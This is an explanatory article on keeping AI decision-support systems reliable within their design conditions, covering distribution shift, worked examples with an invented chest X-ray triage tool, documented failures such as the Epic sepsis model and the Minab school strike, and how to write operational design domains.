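# Reliability and consistency of AI decision-support systems: keeping them within their design conditions

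## What decision-support systems do and what their design conditions are

An AI decision-support system is software that informs a person's decision with an output such as a prediction, ranking or recommendation. The person may be a doctor, a staff officer, a pilot or a loan officer. Developers build the system from data on past cases and test it in a limited range of settings. It can fail in other settings, often without warning, because it returns an answer to almost any input it can process. Much of the work of keeping it reliable is knowing which settings it suits and noticing when the cases no longer come from them.

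A hypothetical tool marks chest X-rays as urgent or not urgent at a hospital that takes 1,000 films a day. Radiologists still read every film, but they read the marked ones first, so the tool changes only the reading order. This can still harm a patient, because if the tool fails to mark a film showing a collapsed lung, that film waits behind hundreds of others.

### Support and action

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates real products of this type. Its *Product Classification* defines them as software that prioritises time-sensitive images for clinicians to review and reports nothing from its analysis except the ranking or alert. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software US law exempts from medical device rules. Among other conditions, the software must inform a clinician's judgment without replacing or directing it. The exemption does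 not cover software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray tool would count as a device even though a radiologist reads every film.

Military usage is similar. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes decision-support systems as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System, which staffs use mainly to find and choose targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in one US Army corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users.

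*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "decision support" for cases in which a human uses the system to make a decision. It treats physical control, such as the final guidance of a missile, as separate. A system that acts by itself also differs from decision support, because no human makes a decision between its output and the effect. For example, the air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis, which the US military deployed in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft on their own once operators activate the automatic mode.

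In finance, decision support can come close to automated decision-making. A credit agency calculates the probability that a person will repay, and a bank uses the score to decide on the loan. Formally, this is decision support. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered such scores from the German agency SCHUFA. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that the score itself was an automated decision wherever a bank draws strongly on it.

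The ruling interprets data protection law, but its reasoning also applies to reliability. If people follow a system's output nearly every time, they repeat its errors, and the human check is mostly nominal. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), raises a related objection to military systems, which is that they shape the set of choices before a human is involved and produce recommendations that are hard to verify under time pressure. The ICRC expects that good tools of this kind may reduce civilian harm, but it insists that they support human decision-making and never replace it. Whether a tool meets that standard depends on how people use it, which cannot be determined from its code. If the night shift stopped reading unmarked films, for example, the X-ray tool would be making the decision on every one of them, even though its software had not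 changed.

### Accuracy, reliability and consistency

Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true or accepted values. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes this definition from an international standard. Two numbers describe the X-ray tool's accuracy. Its sensitivity, the share of urgent films that it marks, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-urgent films that it leaves unmarked, is also 90%.

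NIST defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. A claim of reliability is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the requirement, the period and the conditions. Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 85% every month on films of adult patients from its emergency department. A tool that averages 90% over the year but falls to 70% each January, when the flu patients arrive, is not reliable despite its high average.

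*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) observes that reliability has no standard definition and that its meaning varies between industries. The international standard on AI terms, as the Bureau of Indian Standards quotes it, defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", which includes consistency. The paper also notes that laws, standards and customers can set the performance required of technical equipment, while AI developers mostly measure performance on sets of tasks, some of them standardised as benchmarks. A benchmark score is not a requirement set for a hospital. A common method of assessment is still some way off, since ISO's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* is only a working draft. The engineering definition is more useful to a buyer, who can ask the supplier how long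 the system will be reliable and under what conditions.

Consistency is narrower than reliability. A system is consistent if it gives the same answer to the same case when nothing relevant has changed, whether the case is resubmitted a minute later or comes from a different scanner. Repeatability measures quantify this. A consistent system can still be wrong, as when a tool fails to mark a collapsed lung on the same film in each of a hundred runs.

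A more extreme example is a tool that marks every film "not urgent". It would be perfectly consistent, and if 10% of the films were urgent, it would be right on 900 out of 1,000, the same share as the invented tool. But it would never find an urgent patient. A tool can also be inconsistent while its accuracy looks steady. It might miss ten urgent films each time it runs through the same batch, but a different ten each time, so what happened to any one patient would depend partly on chance.

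### Design conditions

If a system is reliable only under certain conditions, those conditions need to be written down. A system's design conditions are the written statement of the inputs, setting, users and purpose for which its developers built and tested it. For the X-ray tool, the inputs might be frontal chest films of adults aged 18 or over, taken on two named models of scanner in a hospital emergency department where about 10% of films are urgent. The users would be radiologists who will read every film the same day. The purpose would be to order the queue, and the tool must not be used to rule out disease or to send anyone home. Engineers turn such a statement into an operational design domain, a set of named parameters with permitted ranges.

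Probasco and colleagues argue that the more clearly a tool's scope is stated, the easier it is to make sure the tool works within it, and the less likely people are to use the tool for things nobody tested. Regulators ask for some of the evidence behind such a statement. The US regulation on triage software, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, calls for test results broken down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. A single overall figure could hide poor performance on a particular scanner.

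### How the cases can change

A model learns from a collection of past cases, and its test results describe cases like those. Distribution shift is a difference between the data behind the system and the data it meets in use. The standard way to sort such differences needs a little notation. Let x be the film, as a grid of pixel values, and y the right answer for it, urgent or not urgent. Then P(x) describes how often each kind of film turns up, P(y) gives the share of films that are urgent and the share that are not, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given what the film looks like. Together they describe the whole stream of cases, in either of two ways:

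P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

Here P(x|y) is the mix of appearances among the urgent films, or among the non-urgent ones. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) defines dataset shift as any change in P(x, y) between training and use, and distinguishes three forms by which factor of P(x, y) changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. For example, the hospital buys a new scanner that gives paler images, or begins to send more bedside films of patients who cannot stand. A collapsed lung is as urgent as before, and a radiologist would give the same answers. The shift would not harm a model that had learned the true P(y|x) for every possible film, but actual models learn an approximation, which is good where the training films were plentiful and may be poor where they were few. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned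 to identify flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

Label shift, or prevalence shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. Urgent and non-urgent films look the same as before, but the share that are urgent changes, as happens when winter brings more pneumonia or when the hospital lends the tool to a screening clinic where most people are healthy.

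In concept drift, P(y|x) changes but the films do not. Suppose the hospital adopts a new guideline under which doctors only observe a small collapsed lung that they used to treat at once. A film that was correctly labeled "urgent" in March should now be labeled "not urgent" in April. The tool keeps applying the March rule, and inspecting the films alone cannot reveal the problem because they have not changed.

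New classes fit the notation less neatly because they add something to y that the training data did not contain. Flehmig and colleagues classify them as semantic shift, a change in the set of labels or in their meaning, and consider this more dangerous than covariate shift because it invalidates the rules the system learned. If a new lung infection appears, a tool that names diseases will have no name for it. The invented tool has only two answers, so it will assign the new infection to one of them, depending on which older pattern the film resembles.

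Real changes usually combine several of these types. A new children's ward would change the look of the films, the share of urgent ones and the range of diseases at once. The categories are still useful because the remedies differ. More training films from the new scanner may correct a covariate shift but will not fix an outdated rule for what counts as urgent. Fernández-Narro and colleagues stress that in each case the system can keep producing predictions without any warning.

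### The same tool at 10% and at 2%

Label shift can make a model's output less reliable even when the model itself has not got worse. For example, suppose the invented tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In the emergency department, 10% of its 1,000 daily films are urgent, compared with 2% in the screening clinic.

| Films per day | 10% urgent | 2% urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent films | 100 | 20 |
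| Urgent films that the tool flags | 90 | 18 |
| Urgent films that it misses | 10 | 2 |
| Non-urgent films | 900 | 980 |
| Non-urgent films that it flags | 90 | 98 |
| All flagged films | 180 | 116 |
| Share of flagged films that are urgent | 50% | about 16% |
| Share of all films with the right answer | 90% | 90% |

The general formula, with p for the share of urgent films, is Bayes' rule:

P(urgent | flag) = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

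At p = 0.02 this gives 0.018 / 0.116, or about 0.16. In the emergency department, half the flags point to an urgent patient. In the clinic fewer than one in six do, and radiologists who drop their other work for each flag may well stop doing so. The share falls mainly because most of the true alarms are gone, while false alarms rise only slightly, from 90 to 98.

The bottom row of the table shows overall accuracy of 90% in both places, so a hospital that watched only that figure would conclude that nothing had changed. In the clinic, the useless tool that marks every film "not urgent" would score higher, at 98%. The change also has a benefit, because an unflagged film is safer in the clinic, where 2 of 884 are urgent, than in the emergency department, where 10 of 820 are.

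The calculation assumes that P(x|y) is constant, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting. This assumption is often too optimistic. People in a screening clinic may have earlier disease with fainter signs than people who arrive by ambulance. If the tool is worse at detecting faint signs, its sensitivity will fall along with the prevalence.

### Two different tests for a case

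It is tempting to treat "outside the design conditions" and "out-of-distribution" as two names for one thing. They are separate tests, and a film can pass either and fail the other. To apply the design conditions, someone compares the case with a document. A case is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the same statistical source as the training data, and to judge that, someone has to compare it with the data. (Detectors attempt this automatically.)

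A frontal film of an adult emergency department patient, taken on one of the two named scanners, could meet every written condition even though the patient's heart is on the right side of the chest, a rare arrangement present from birth. No training film looked like that, and nobody who wrote the conditions thought to exclude it.

It is at least as easy to produce the reverse, a case that falls outside the design conditions even though its input resembles the training data. A tall boy of 17 is one year below the tool's minimum age, yet his film may be indistinguishable from hundreds in the training set. If a nurse uses the tool at night to decide which patients may go home, the films are the kind it was trained on, but the use breaches the conditions on users and purpose, which no analysis of the pixels could detect.

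The clinic with 2% urgent films breaches the condition on prevalence, though each film there could have come from the emergency department. Flehmig and colleagues describe data drift as a sequence of OOD cases. That description works for new scanners or new diseases, but not for a shift in prevalence, where the mix of cases changes while each case still looks ordinary.

Researchers also disagree about how much the term OOD should cover. Flehmig and colleagues explain that in theory it covers both covariate shift and semantic shift. In practice, most detection research targets semantic shift and expects a good model to handle covariate shift, since an alarm for every unfamiliar-looking input would stop many cases that the system handles correctly. At the hospital whose new scanner produces pale films, an alarm on every film would make the tool useless, but without any alarm, staff would be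 assuming that the tool reads pale films correctly, which nobody knows until someone has tested it on them.

The tool can still misread a film that is within its design conditions and typical of its training data. On an ordinary day in the emergency department, when every film passes both tests, it gets 100 films wrong.

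## How these systems fail when conditions change

The hospital knew the X-ray tool's error rates when it bought the tool, so it can plan for the hundred errors the tool makes each day. When conditions change, the tool makes errors that nobody has counted, and in several documented cases such errors continued for years.

### Features that work at only one hospital

A model learns whatever features separate the urgent films from the others in its training data, whether or not they relate to disease. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the answer in the data at hand but not elsewhere.

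*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) looked for shortcuts in models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 frontal films from Mount Sinai Hospital, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana, partly because most Mount Sinai films came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

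The study measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen film with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A model trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 also overstated how well the model detected pneumonia at the original hospitals, since its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. The combined figure could be higher than both because more than 90% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

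A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the films from both hospitals. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the network could identify the hospital from the token, but also from most other parts of the image. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency films from its ward films without error. The researchers discovered only when they reviewed the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency films had inverted colours.

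To check that the models exploited such differences, the researchers built five artificial training sets. Pneumonia appeared in 5% of the films in each set, but the share of cases from each of the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
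| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model that performed best on data from the training hospitals performed worst on data from Indiana. When the training hospitals had equal rates, identifying the hospital gave no advantage, and performance was about the same on both sets of data.

The Indiana set contained only 39 films with pneumonia, so its results are imprecise. Two of the study's five comparisons between home and outside hospitals showed no significant drop, so a model does not always get worse at a new hospital. However, testing only on films from the home hospitals cannot show whether it will. A developer who had tested only at the first two hospitals would have kept reporting 0.931. These were research models, so no patient was harmed.

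The problem reappeared during the pandemic. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) describes a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% when tested across datasets. It also warns that when a dataset's scans of sick and healthy people come from separate sources, a model can get the right answer by recognising the source.

Some shortcuts exist at every hospital. Zech and colleagues note that many NIH X-rays of collapsed lungs also show the chest drain that doctors insert to treat them. If the developers of the invented tool had trained it on such X-rays, it might flag patients who already have a drain and miss those who still need one. Relying on the drain would raise the tool's score on standard tests, because the drain does predict the label.

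### A warning that came after the doctors

Traces of treatment also affected one of the most widely used prediction tools in American hospitals, a model that predicts sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes.

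Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

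A score of 6 or more counted as an alert. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18%, and about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of them. The cases it caught included 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic used billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis, although hospitals do not bill consistently. Epic also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026),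 adds that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics could therefore raise the score, and the model would appear to have predicted what the doctor already thought.

Epic's figures measured how well the model agreed with doctors about patients they had recognised as having sepsis, but hospitals wanted a warning before doctors noticed. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and its onset, and did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

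The Michigan results appeared about three years after the model's release. The problem would not have been obvious in day-to-day use, because an alert on a patient who has sepsis looks like a success unless someone checks whether treatment had already begun.

Performance also varied with the patients. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a follow-up at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside evaluations.

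Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used fixed coefficients, while the second trains on local data using a clinical definition of sepsis. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues compared the two on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The second version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

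Most alerts from the new version are still false. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The score needed to catch that 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it intended, even though the software was nominally the same. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

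### Clinics unlike the test

A model can also pass a large test on the right population and still run into trouble with conditions the test didn't cover. Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for its millions of people with diabetes, a disease that can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google developed a system that looks for this damage in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports a test of the system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The system missed fewer patients who needed a referral than the human graders did, but it raised slightly more false alarms.

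Every image in that test was gradable, meaning clear enough to judge. A screening clinic cannot choose its cases this way, because patients whose photographs are unclear still need an answer. If the room is too bright, for example, a patient's pupils narrow and the photograph may come out dark.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the system's deployment in eleven Thai clinics by watching it in use and interviewing the nurses. They identified several social and environmental factors that affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. Observations and interviews are better for identifying causes than for estimating how many patients each one affected. The problems did not go unnoticed for years, because Google had sent researchers into the clinics to look for them.

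A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, was more encouraging about the model itself. It followed 7,651 Thai patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020, and found that the system detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy. Retinal specialists also checked every image as a safeguard. The programme referred patients with ungradable images too, so a bad photograph led to further care. The two studies are compatible, and a hospital needs both kinds of evidence, because the first examined how clinics worked with the system and the second measured how well it recognised disease.

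### Confident scores on unfamiliar inputs

A model can give its most extreme scores to the cases it has the least basis for judging. The reason is visible in logistic regression, the method behind Epic's first model. The model multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a total z, and converts it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose z lay between −3 and 3 for nearly all the training cases, which gives probabilities from about 5% to 95%. A new patient with an extreme or mistyped laboratory value might produce a z of 7, and the model would report a probability of 99.9%. The formula does not account for how many similar patients were in the training data. As the input moves further in the same direction, the probability keeps rising toward 100%.

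The pneumonia networks in Zech and colleagues' study also end with this function, although the steps before it are much more complicated. Models made of decision trees, such as Epic's second version, instead put an extreme value in the same branch as the highest values in the training data and treat it the same way, however far beyond them it lies. With either kind of model, the score itself does not show that the input was unfamiliar.

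Missing inputs can also make scores unreliable, as they do in Epic's second version. During a patient's first hour in hospital, scores calculated without a complete blood count result vary so much that Epic recommends leaving them out of evaluations. A score of 40 in that hour looks the same as a score of 40 the next day. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four sites for this reason, with the highest share at Michigan. Epic found this limit in its own testing, so hospitals can plan for it. However, a hospital that reads only the AUC will not learn that the model had no reliable score before sepsis began for up to three in ten of its sepsis patients.

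### An old record in a fast system

A system's input data can change abruptly, as when a laboratory test changed at the Israeli health provider Clalit. The data can also become outdated if they stay the same after the conditions they describe have changed.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Other counts are higher, such as the figure of at least 175 in *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026).

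The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the compound and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and markings for children's games. US targeting records still listed the site as a military facility.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes. According to an earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), the analyst recorded them in 2019 in a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. The US Government Accountability Office criticised its "long-standing deficiencies"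 in 2020, and its replacement is years behind schedule. The wrong classification therefore survived for about nine years after the site had visibly changed, and for seven years after the analyst recorded the change.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven, an AI targeting system, with its old classification, and that it then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven helped cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command, which ran the operation, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no one from any such team reviewed the site.

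The officials also said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding defects in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

These details come mainly from unnamed officials. A preliminary military review in March attributed the strike to a US "targeting error", according to Turse. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and President Trump said that nobody may ever be able to say what happened. The Pentagon had not released its full report by late September 2026. That month, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States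 had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the United States denies the mission's claims.

AI's exact role is also unsettled. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that the military used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in Iran. The article adds that no available reporting establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The head of Central Command maintains that humans make the final decisions on what to strike.

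### Model failure and data failure

A data failure occurs when the system receives false information but processes it as designed, while a model failure occurs when the system draws the wrong conclusion from correct information. To tell them apart, one can ask whether correcting only the data or replacing only the model would have prevented the error.

From what is known so far, Minab was a data failure. If the database had listed a school, the site would presumably never have been proposed as a target. A better method of ranking targets would not have helped, because the database listed an active naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard, which is what the planners were looking for. A detector of out-of-distribution inputs would probably not have flagged the false entry either, since it had the same form as a true one.

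Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, classifies the strike the same way and argues that a human consulting the same database would have reached the same conclusion. That is probably true of someone who consulted only the database. But the analyst in 2019 looked at the site and noticed that it had changed, so a reviewer with recent images and enough time might have caught the error.

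Software might also have caught the error. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that after the strike Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that these have already found some anomalies. Minab was a data failure, but that doesn't settle who should have checked the data. Some staff assumed Maven performed a check that its maker says was never its responsibility. People often trust automated output too much, but these staff also seem to have misunderstood what the tool was for.

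Santoro puts the sepsis model in the same category, but the evidence points to problems with the model itself rather than with Michigan's records. He argues that the records were incomplete and inconsistently coded, so a clinician using them would have had the same compromised information. Singh's explanation is about how Epic defined sepsis and its onset when it developed the model. Wong and colleagues, in the 2026 study, also cite the model's use of antibiotics as predictors, the choice of labels and its limited ability to generalise.

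Their comparison also comes close to the second half of the test, which changes the model but keeps the data the same. Both versions of Epic's model scored the same patients at the same hospitals, and the new version performed better at every hospital, with an AUC of 0.82 at Michigan. This suggests that poor records were not the main obstacle, since they should have limited the new model too.

The comparison is not perfectly fair. The new version was trained on each hospital's own past patients, using the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used to evaluate it. Its alerts may also have influenced when doctors ordered tests, and Michigan's records may have improved since 2019. Still, the new version's AUC remained between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

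Santoro blames the inputs a system receives in use, which he distinguishes from its training data. The sepsis failure could be blamed on data only in the sense that training labels are data too. More complete records at Michigan would not have changed what Epic's first model was learning to predict, which was the moment when a doctor steps in. Epic had to change that target.

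## Writing down the design conditions

A written statement of design conditions lets developers and users settle questions before anyone relies on the system, such as who checks Maven's data for outdated entries. They can write it in five steps. They state the decision and who makes it, list the parameters that affect performance, set ranges for those parameters and forbid bad combinations, say how staff will measure each parameter while the system is in use, and state what happens to a case outside the limits.

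### The five steps for the X-ray tool

The X-ray tool supports only the decision about which film a radiologist reads next. Describing its purpose as "finding urgent disease" would be too broad, because that would also cover a nurse deciding at night who may go home. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests asking applicants which uses their system is not meant for. For the X-ray tool, those uses are ruling out disease and sending patients home.

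A parameter belongs on the list if changing it could change the error rate. Developers can find candidates in radiologists' experience, failures elsewhere and test results broken down by group. For the invented tool, the list is the patient's age, the projection (frontal or side view), the patient's position, the scanner, the image quality and the share of films that are urgent.

Some ranges follow from the training data. The developer had no films of children, so the minimum age is 18. The data can also rule out a combination of values that are acceptable separately. Suppose the training films from scanner model A show patients both standing and lying down, but nearly all those from model B show patients standing. The tool may then read any of these kinds of film except those from model B of patients lying down.

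Other ranges follow from what the hospital needs. If it wants at least one flag in three to be genuine, Bayes' rule gives the lowest acceptable share of urgent films, p:

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)) ≥ 1/3, so p ≥ 0.1/1.9, or about 5.3%

The upper limit depends on the workload. The tool flags 100 + 800p of the 1,000 daily films. If radiologists can prioritize at most 220, p can be no higher than 15%. The hospital might therefore write "6% to 15%", which leaves a small margin at the bottom. The screening clinic, at 2%, is well below this range. Both limits assume that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%.

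| Condition | Permitted | How the hospital checks it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 or over | Date of birth in the image file | Film gets the label "not assessed" |
| Projection | Frontal | View recorded in the image file | "Not assessed" |
| Scanner and position | Model A, standing or lying; model B, standing only | Scanner and position in the image file | "Not assessed" |
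| Image quality | Exposure within set limits, both lungs fully in the frame | Exposure value from the scanner, automatic check of the frame | "Not assessed"; technician considers a new film |
| Share of urgent films | 6% to 15% | Weekly count from radiologists' reports | Head of department decides whether to suspend the tool |
| Purpose | Ordering the queue, with every film read the same day | Times in the reading log | Hospital suspends the tool until radiologists read every film again |

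Software can check the conditions on age, projection, scanner and image quality as each film arrives. The share of urgent films has to be measured across many films, so staff have to count them. If the true share were 7%, the daily figure would fall below 6% by chance about one day in ten, but the weekly figure almost never would. The reading log is an indirect check on what the system is used for. It cannot show why a nurse opened a film, but it shows whether radiologists have stopped reading the unmarked ones.

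If the tool left a child's film unmarked instead of labelling it "not assessed", radiologists would make the dangerous assumption that the tool had classified the film as non-urgent.

### The whole system and its machine-learning part

Aviation engineers have long recorded the conditions in which an aircraft must work. EASA's concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) makes this practice more formal and splits the conditions into two levels. The operational domain (OD) describes the conditions for the whole system, including geography and weather, and the operational design domain (ODD) describes those for the part that contains the machine-learning model.

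Under EASA's guidance, a developer first identifies the people who will use the system, their responsibilities and the training they should have. It then lists their tasks and writes a "concept of operations", which describes how people will use the system in practice, both when it works and when it performs badly. The operational domain (OD) is part of that document, and the operational design domain (ODD) refines the OD.

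The ODD often needs parameters that would mean little to a pilot, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. Its ranges can be narrower than the OD's if the model performs well only in part of the domain. In rare cases they can be wider, because training on cases beyond a limit may improve performance near it. In both the OD and the ODD, the permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, as with the two scanners.

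At the hospital, the whole system has to place every film in the queue, including children's. The OD therefore covers all ages, but the model's ODD starts at 18. Writing down both shows the gap, which the hospital could fill with a simple rule that puts children's films at the front of the queue. The developer might also train the model on films of patients aged 16 and 17 so that it reads those of 18-year-olds better, but the hospital would still send the 17-year-old's film to the front of the queue without an answer from the tool.

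EASA expects developers to revise the ODD several times during training and suggests they could stop once the model meets its performance requirements. But a developer can make almost any model pass by narrowing the ODD until only easy cases remain. A buyer should ask what share of its own cases the final ODD includes. A tool with 95% sensitivity on half the films may be less useful than one with 90% on nearly all of them.

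EASA also asks experts to review whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete, but it does not explain how to derive them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, points out this lack of guidance and proposes a standard table format for both domains and a process for filling it in.

### Data inside, at the edge of and outside the domain

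Carmakers usually describe an ODD through driving scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) instead classifies the data that a model may receive. It sorts the parameters into environmental ones such as air temperature, operational ones such as altitude, and those describing the health of the system itself. System health is easy to forget. The X-ray tool's table, for example, lists the permitted scanners but does not specify whether the tool may read films from a scanner with a failing detector.

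Their main example is an aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which it must fly properly. A software component handles takeoffs from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, at speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4, where the Mach number is the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound. Too little data exists on takeoffs below sea level, so the engineers restrict the model inside the component to sea level and above, and the component must handle lower airfields another way.

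| Type of data | Meaning | Takeoff model | X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet | Patient aged 50, standing, clear film |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level | Patient who turned 18 today |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level | Patient who turned 18 today, lowest permitted exposure |
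| Outlier | Outside the domain | Takeoff below sea level | Patient aged 9 |
| Inlier | Appears to be inside because of a data error | 20,000 feet entered as 2,000 | Patient aged 9 entered as 90 |
| Novelty | Meets the written limits but should be outside, because a parameter is missing | Takeoff in unusually warm air | Adult whose heart is on the right |

The classification depends on the domain. A takeoff at Mach 0.1 and sea level is an edge case for the model but an ordinary case for the component, whose limit is lower. Some corner cases cannot occur. For example, no aircraft takes off from 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high.

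The types need different remedies. Developers have to show that the model works on edge cases and on corner cases that can occur. The surrounding software should stop outliers before they reach the model. For inliers, Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent sources. The hospital, for example, might check the age in the image file against the patient's record.

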